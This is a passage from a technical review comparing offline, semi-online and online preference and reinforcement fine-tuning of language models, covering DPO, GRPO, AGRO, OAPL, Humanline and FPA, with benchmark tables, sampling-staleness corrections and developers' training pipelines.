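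The same paper compares offline and online training with the same reward model, ArmoRM. Kim, Yun and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using as many offline passes through the data as online rounds. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 32.0% with length correction and 31.4% without.

| Loss | Offline, corrected | Online, corrected | Offline, raw | Online, raw |
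|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 45.4% | 41.2% | 43.5% |
| Soft-label cross-entropy | 36.5% | 44.0% | 37.0% | 44.1% |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 42.9% | 33.1% | 41.7% |

Online training beat offline training with every loss. The REBEL comparison is less controlled, because online REBEL changes its reference policy each round and so moves towards a different target. The results don't include KL divergences, so we can't rule out that the online models moved further from the starting model.

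In a smaller summarisation test, offline DPO trained for five epochs on the responses from the first online round. It stopped improving after about one epoch and then started to get worse, while online DPO kept improving. Both runs began with the same responses and labels, so the difference came from the later samples in the online run.

### Is judging easier to learn than generating?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proposes that the benefit of online methods comes mainly from the reward model. For many tasks, recognising a good answer is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn an accurate reward model from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is optimal for this simple reward model, which restricts the search to policies that are optimal for simple reward models.

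Suppose summaries A, B, C and D contain 0, 1, 2 and 3 key facts. Comparisons among A, B and C could teach a reward model to count facts, and it would then score D correctly without training on it. DPO learns from the same comparisons, but it has to turn them into word-by-word probabilities that make a three-fact summary likely.

The equivalence theorem seems to contradict this, since every reward function corresponds to an optimal policy and the reverse. But the conversion is much harder in one direction. A language model chooses one token at a time, and for a partial response h and next token a, the optimal policy is

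$$\pi^*(a\mid x,h)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x,h)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,h,a)}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

The average is over all the ways the reference policy might finish the response. To get each token right, the policy has to predict how well those endings would score, whereas a reward model only has to score the finished text.

The paper's main experiments use DPO for both online and offline training, with Pythia models trained to summarise Reddit posts. For the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt, and a reward model trained on the original comparisons picked the best and worst. GPT-4o compared the resulting models' summaries with human-written ones.

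| Training | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after one offline pass | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The number of gradient steps does not explain the gap, since one online round beats two offline passes for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. However, the policy generated all its summaries before each round of training, so online DPO from the starting model is, strictly speaking, an offline run on better-chosen data. That data came from the starting policy, and each pair was the best and worst of 25 summaries. These results therefore support the DeepMind finding that stored responses should come from near the starting policy, but they provide little evidence about continuous sampling.

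Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rate by only about half a point, which suggests that the benefit of extra samples is not merely easier optimisation. To check whether reward models benefit more than policies from varied data, another test replaced the human comparisons with pairs from the starting policy alone, labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO from the starting model then scored only two points more than offline DPO (58.8% against 56.8%), as expected when both use the same source of responses. A further round from the offline model still raised the win rate to 65.2%.

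Some direct evidence suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Reward models with 1.4 billion parameters picked the best of 25 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as reward models as large as the policy. Making the policy larger did improve the summaries.

The proposal also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as generating, and two tests support this. In the first, summaries were only two words long, which left almost no endings to anticipate, and an online round raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The second used ROUGE-L to reward word overlap with a hidden human summary. A perfect judge would have to know the hidden summary, and a model that knew it could easily write the answer. The score was 0.354 after offline DPO and 0.352 after the additional online round.

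Both tests came out as predicted, but both results also have simpler possible explanations. A reward model cannot learn to match text it never sees, so its labels in the ROUGE-L test were probably poor, and a poor reward model would remove the online advantage regardless of what caused that advantage. The two-word task also changed the source of the responses and the labels, which could explain its result. The paper never directly measures the complexity of a judge or a policy, so its explanation remains a well-supported hypothesis.

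### Does a separate preference model fit the data better?

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar view through the diagnostic experiment that led to DP3O. They trained an explicit preference model and a DPO policy from the same starting checkpoint, with the same Anthropic dialogues, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. They then used the DPO policy's implicit rewards as a second preference model and compared it with the explicit one.

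On validation pairs, the explicit model's probabilities were closer to the true ones. The experimenters also generated between 2 and 16 responses to each test prompt and used each model to pick the best and worst. The explicit model was more accurate for every number of responses. This ranking test is more persuasive, because implicit rewards on the wrong scale would distort the probabilities without changing the order.

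*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* narrows down the cause by testing a case between a separate reward model and DPO, a policy trained on comparisons without a reference model. For the 1.4-billion-parameter models, the average likelihood on validation pairs was 0.593 for the separate reward model, 0.567 for the policy without a reference model and 0.526 for DPO. Building the score from token probabilities therefore made the fit worse, and measuring those probabilities against a reference model made it even worse. Models that fitted the validation pairs better were also better at picking the best of many new summaries.

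Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the output layer. A reward model ends in a single set of weights that produces one number, while a policy needs a set of weights for every token in the vocabulary, typically 50,000, and sums a log-ratio over the tokens in the response. Their error bound grows with the logarithm of the number of functions a model can represent, so a more flexible model may need more data. They acknowledge that this is only suggestive for neural networks, but they also found that soft labels from an implicit preference model produced a worse policy than soft labels from an explicit one.

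A better-fitting judge can't explain the whole gap between online and offline training. In the true-judge runs of Sun and colleagues and the ArmoRM runs of Kim, Yun and colleagues, both kinds of training used the same judge, and online training still did better. DP3O, which adds a separate preference model to offline training, closed only about half of the gap to iterative DPO. The most plausible explanation is that a separate model judges new responses more accurately than the policy's implicit reward does, and that sampling applies those judgements to the responses the policy is currently likely to give.

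### Where offline methods equal or beat online ones

The clearest cases where online methods fail to beat offline ones involve a bad reward model. Sun and colleagues used a poor learned reward model, and Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the labels in their iterative DPO runs. Offline methods cannot search for new responses that such a model overrates.

Sampling also adds little when the stored data already contain the responses the reward model scores highest. Tang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tajwar and colleagues that found no clear online advantage in that situation. This may be why supervised training on the winners did so well offline on Chatbot Arena, although the experiments don't establish the reason.

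Online gains can also be limited to the qualities the reward model measures. The offline and online DPO models of Kim, Yun and colleagues scored almost the same on general benchmarks. Offline DPO scored higher on ARC science questions (65.6% against 64.5%) and TruthfulQA (57.2% against 55.5%), while online DPO scored higher on school mathematics (77.3% against 76.5%).

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports similarly small differences on a ten-point scale covering eight kinds of task, from mathematics to role play. With Llama-3.2-3B, the offline methods SimPO and DPO scored 6.62 and 6.45, ahead of GRPO at 6.36 and PPO at 6.23. With SmolLM-3B, PPO scored highest at 4.94, while DPO and GRPO scored 4.70 and 4.69. The untrained models scored 6.33 and 4.84, so most of the training had little effect on this measure. These scores don't measure how well each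 method optimises its reward, but they suggest that a developer who cares mainly about general ability may see no benefit from the extra computation that online sampling requires.

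## How often must new responses be sampled to close the gap?

Training schedules range from offline, which never replaces the stored responses, to fully online, which replaces them after every update. The schedules in between differ in how old a response is when the policy trains on it. If a schedule near the offline end works as well as fully online training, developers don't need to generate new responses at every step.

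### The training cycle

*DORA* (2026), which describes a system for large-scale training, divides each cycle into three stages. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward and reference models evaluate them, and training updates the policy. In a semi-online schedule, a separate copy of the policy, called the generator, samples enough responses for s updates. The policy trains on those responses, and the generator then receives the policy's new weights. Training is fully online when s = 1 and offline when s = ∞.

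With s = 10, the responses are fresh at the first update and nine updates old at the tenth. A larger s saves time because the generator can answer all the prompts for an interval in parallel and load new weights less often. It doesn't by itself reduce the number of responses that training needs.

*Part II* (2025), a report on the ROLL Flash system, describes asynchronous training, in which sampling and training run at the same time on separate hardware so that neither waits for the other. The policy then changes while responses wait to be used, and *DORA* limits how many versions behind the policy they can be. Even sampling with s = 1 may not be exactly on-policy. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software used to generate text quickly can assign slightly different probabilities from the training software, even with identical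 weights.

### How much of the gap does semi-online training close?

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* compares sampling schedules directly. Researchers at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and ordinary chat prompts. A program checked the mathematics answers, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the chat responses. For DPO, the researchers paired a random correct answer with a random wrong one in mathematics, and the best response with the worst in chat. GRPO used the rewards themselves.

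The first two columns below give accuracy on mathematics tests. The last two give scores on chat benchmarks, with length correction for AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
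| DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| Online GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

In mathematics, sampling new responses every 100 updates recovered the whole gap between offline and online DPO on Math500 and 2.9 of the 3.2 points on NuminaMath. Chat needed more frequent sampling. Sampling every 10 updates recovered 28.4 of 29.9 points on AlpacaEval but only 4.8 of 12.2 on Arena-Hard, where sampling every 5 updates recovered 11.6. The researchers found sampling every 100 updates too unstable for chat. They had only 1,000 chat prompts, so 100 updates would have meant about three passes through them.

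The number of updates is a rough guide to when to sample new responses, because a higher learning rate moves the policy further in each update. A schedule that works with one set of prompts may also fail with another.

DPO and GRPO performed similarly when both were online, so the age of the responses mattered more than the loss. But GRPO ran only with fresh responses, so the study doesn't show how well it works with older ones. Some DPO runs updated the reference policy along with the generator. In mathematics, keeping the reference fixed increased the risk that answers would become very short and less accurate. Updating the reference changes the target, as in REBEL, so part of the online advantage may come from a weaker constraint to stay close to the starting model.

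The gains didn't carry over between tasks. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, whereas training on both kinds of prompt raised it to 57.3%.

### Why old responses mislead a policy gradient

In the running example, a policy gradient that always uses data from the reference policy misses the optimum. Suppose that β = 1, the baseline is the average score, the KL penalty is computed exactly, and each response has its own adjustable parameter. Response A makes up 40% of the data however rarely the trained policy gives it, so its low score reduces its parameter by the same amount in every update. The KL penalty raises the parameter, but by less and less as A becomes rare. A's probability therefore approaches zero, and the policy settles at about 0.36 for B, 0.41 for C and 0.23 for D, whereas the optimum gives D 0.43. With fresh samples from the trained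 policy, A would appear less often as its probability fell, and the two effects would balance at the optimum.

Importance weights correct this bias on average, but each weight is a product of per-token probability ratios, so the weights become extremely noisy for long responses. For a 1,000-token response, the weight is about 21,000 if every token has become 1% more likely and about 0.00004 if every token has become 1% less likely.

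Many methods therefore weight each token by its own ratio, which is 1.01 in the first case. This is much steadier, but it doesn't correct for the change in the response as a whole. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li et al., 2026) shows that the error in the update is at most proportional to e^D − 1, where D is the sum of the absolute log-ratios of all the tokens. Here D is about 10, so the bound is too large to show that the error is small.

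### Taming the weights

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reviews several ways to limit extreme weights. CISPO clips the ratio for each token, while GSPO clips a length-normalised ratio for the whole response. M2PO drops the tokens with the most extreme ratios until the average squared weight in the batch falls below a limit.

Clipping can remove the signal from tokens whose probabilities have changed most. Li and colleagues instead apply rejection sampling to each token. A token passes with a probability equal to its ratio divided by the largest ratio of any token at that position. Tokens that pass follow the current policy's distribution and get a weight of 1. Tokens that fail keep their old ratio, but the test has changed their distribution too, so some bias remains. The procedure adds about 1% to training time.

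Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*Stable Asynchrony*, 2026) reduce the learning rate when the effective sample size shows that a few responses carry most of the weight, and choose a baseline that minimises the noise. Training stayed stable with responses 128 updates old.

*GAC* (2026) shows how quickly ageing responses harm training without a good correction. With Qwen3-8B, GRPO on fresh responses averaged 53.8% on seven reasoning benchmarks. When the responses were 16 updates old, the paper's own method averaged 53.7%, but M2PO and another earlier correction scored 4 to 5 points lower. At 32 updates, uncorrected GRPO collapsed.

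### Losses for responses of any age

Importance weights are unnecessary if the loss has the same optimum wherever the responses come from. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, build their method, AGRO, on this idea. AGRO minimises the variance of the regularised reward R_θ, which is zero at the optimum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mu}(\pi_\theta)=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\big(R_\theta(y)\big)\Big]$$

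The source μ can be a fixed dataset, a buffer of recent responses or the current policy. The update is the same as CoPG's up to a constant when the responses are stored, and becomes the ordinary RLHF policy gradient when they are fresh.

A separate on-policy version accounts for the fact that changing the policy changes the responses it samples. It adds a term that lowers the probability of responses whose R_θ is far above or below the average. On the MATH dataset with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this version improved on the starting model by about 7%, compared with 4% for the ordinary policy gradient. However, if a model solves a problem 30% of the time and β is tiny, the extra term makes the first update on that problem push towards wrong answers, because solving it less often also reduces the variance of a 0/1 reward.

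In a fully offline test, where the starting model generated all the responses, AGRO reached a higher peak than a KL-regularised policy gradient, while a policy gradient without the KL penalty deteriorated after repeated passes. Tang, Cohen and colleagues also replaced about half of the fresh responses with older ones from a buffer. This slowed training but achieved the same reward at a given KL divergence. In the DeepMind experiments, offline training generally did worse than online training at the same KL divergence. The results may differ because a half-fresh batch is much closer to online training than a fixed dataset is. AGRO can still become unstable when the data are very old.

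Ritter and colleagues rely on a similar regression in their method, OAPL, but estimate the constant directly. With π_gen for the generator's policy and G responses per prompt, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{gen}}(y_i\mid x)}-r(x,y_i)+\hat V(x)\right)^2,\qquad \hat V(x)=\beta\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

The same responses are used for both training and estimating the constant. Such estimates fail for learned rewards when β is small, but with 0/1 rewards, one correct answer in the group is enough to give a usable estimate. If every answer is wrong, all the targets are zero and the regression keeps the policy close to the generator.

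OAPL rarely synchronises the generator with the policy being trained, and it discards the old responses each time it does. In coding experiments, the policy ran up to about 400 updates ahead of the generator. OAPL matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with a modified GRPO, using about a third as many generated responses. On three mathematics competitions, OAPL beat GRPO with importance weights. However, its KL penalty measures distance from the latest generator, which changes at each synchronisation, so the loss does not limit the policy's total distance from the original model.

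### Can a modified loss replace new responses?

*Humanline* makes the stronger claim that training on good stored data can match online training if the loss changes. It extends the prospect theory behind KTO. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, and the paper proposes sampling training responses according to how likely people perceive them to be. Fresh samples come closer to that perceived distribution than most stored data, and PPO's clipping reproduces part of the distortion.

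In practice, Humanline makes two changes to DPO, KTO or GRPO. Every k updates, it replaces the reference policy with the policy from just before the latest update. It also clips each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss. With k = 1, the implicit rewards reflect only the latest update, so DPO's weight on each pair stays near one half instead of shrinking as the policy learns.

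The main experiments used UltraFeedback prompts with ArmoRM as the reward model. Each cell below gives the AlpacaEval 2 win rate with and without length correction.

| Model and loss | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, KTO | 17.4% / 14.1% | 22.2% / 14.7% | 22.5% / 19.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 18.1% / 16.1% | 24.8% / 20.2% | 25.0% / 23.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, GRPO | 15.5% / 12.6% | 25.2% / 18.1% | 25.1% / 18.8% |
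| Gemma-2-27B, DPO | 56.6% / 45.2% | 67.5% / 61.4% | 66.5% / 74.2% |

The corrected win rates support the claim, but the raw ones support it only for GRPO. With KTO, Humanline recovered 0.6 of the 5.3 raw points between offline and online training. With Gemma, it recovered 16.2 of 29 points. The online runs drew new responses only about every 32 updates, but sampling at every update gave no better results. Training on groups of two may still have held online GRPO back, because it limits the use of the scores.

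The source of the stored responses also matters. In the Llama rows, they came from another copy of the starting model, so they were on-policy when training began. Responses from Gemma-2-9B worked equally well for Llama and were also used for the Gemma row. But when Gemma-2-27B trained on responses from Llama-3-8B, Humanline's corrected win rate was only 56.3%. In these experiments, stored responses worked poorly when the starting model assigned them very low probability, which developers can quickly check before training.

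Most of the improvement came from updating the reference. A simpler explanation for this than human perception is that a moving reference lets the policy move further from its starting point. The results therefore don't show that stored data are enough to optimise the RLHF objective with a fixed reference.

In the semi-online mathematics test, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained with GRPO on responses sampled in bulk every 64 updates. Ordinary GRPO was significantly less accurate on this schedule than when sampling at every update, but Humanline matched the online accuracy of 59.3%. Training collapsed when the reference model was updated at every step but worked when it was updated every 12 to 24 steps.

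### Offline training for reasoning models

Some developers have dropped the online stage for mathematical reasoning. In *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model then answered 6,068 hard problems eight times each. They removed problems whose eight answers were all right or all wrong, along with very long correct answers, which left 30,215 responses, about half of them correct. The loss raises the geometric mean of the token probabilities in correct answers and lowers it in wrong ones, with no KL penalty or importance weights.

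Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 84.2% to 85.6% on AIME 2025. Lu and colleagues describe the method as more stable and efficient than GRPO, but they compare the result with other published models, not with a GRPO run from the same starting point. The model was also strong before this stage, and they acknowledge that offline training is best suited to refining such models because it can't keep finding better solutions as the policy improves.

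*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* examines why this loss can fail in longer training. Lowering the probability of a wrong solution also lowers the probability of correct ones that share many of its steps, a form of likelihood displacement. The loss pushes a wrong answer's probability down less strongly as that probability falls, but by then the shared steps may already have become less likely.

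The paper's method, FPA, reduces the push earlier by predicting where the policy is heading. It extends the change in the network's outputs since the start of training by a factor λ:

$$\hat\pi(\text{token})\;\propto\;\pi_\theta(\text{token})^{1+\lambda}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{token})^{-\lambda}$$

Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the probability of one has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. With λ = 2, its predicted probability is 0.23, and the method uses this lower value to weight the update.

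The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. "Plain loss" is the one Lu and colleagues used.

| Model | Start | DPO | KTO | Plain loss | FPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.8% | 47.9% | 46.2% | 46.3% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.6% | 45.6% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.6% | 29.7% | 29.3% | 29.7% | 30.9% |

FPA beat every offline method on average, but on Llama it gained only 1.2 points over the starting model. The paper also reports accuracy comparable to GRPO's in a fraction of the computing time. An offline version of A*-PO, the regression from which OAPL derives, scored 44.8% on Qwen3-4B-Base, below DPO. OAPL's good results may therefore depend heavily on its occasional sampling of new responses, although the two papers used different models and data.

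### How developers combine the stages

Cohere used both offline and online training for Command A. It trained separate expert models for different skills and merged them. The coding expert learned offline with CoPG, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward and −1 for answers with no code. To keep this stage stable, Cohere started from a merged model, mixed in supervised training and averaged the result with the earlier weights. Cohere also used offline CoPG to train the model to use tools.

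After the final merge, Cohere fine-tuned the model on the best of four sampled answers. It then alternated between offline preference training and online CoPG, with two new responses per prompt, until human ratings stopped improving. Cohere found that alternating improved human preference while limiting regressions and exploitation of the reward model.

Other companies have used related methods. LG AI Research used SimPER, which the FPA paper identifies as a special case of the plain loss, in large-scale training. According to Ritter and colleagues, Kimi K2's training uses a squared regression with a group average in place of the exact constant, and DeepSeek-V3.2's discards responses that have become unlikely under the current policy.

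Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) find in their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, that recent systems increasingly combine such stages. Their explanation suggests training first on responses from elsewhere, which can teach a model behaviour it rarely produces by itself, and then on the model's own responses, to correct the mistakes it actually makes.

### What sampling costs

Generating responses usually takes the most time. In the *Humanline* experiments on four H100 processors, online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as offline GRPO, while the offline Humanline version took about twice as long as offline GRPO. The online runs didn't overlap generation with training, so an asynchronous system would narrow the difference. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that asynchronous training on a tool-use task matched the results of synchronous training and was 2.5 times faster.

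Offline methods still need someone to generate and score the responses, and QRPO needs extra reference scores before training. But Lu and colleagues point out that developers can reuse a fixed dataset to compare losses and learning rates without generating responses again, whereas each new online run has to repeat the sampling and scoring.

Memory use depends on the loss as well as the sampling schedule. DPO trains on two responses per prompt, while GRPO usually trains on more. If the dataset and reference model are fixed, developers can compute the reference probabilities once, then unload both the reference and reward models. Humanline saves less memory this way because its reference model keeps changing.
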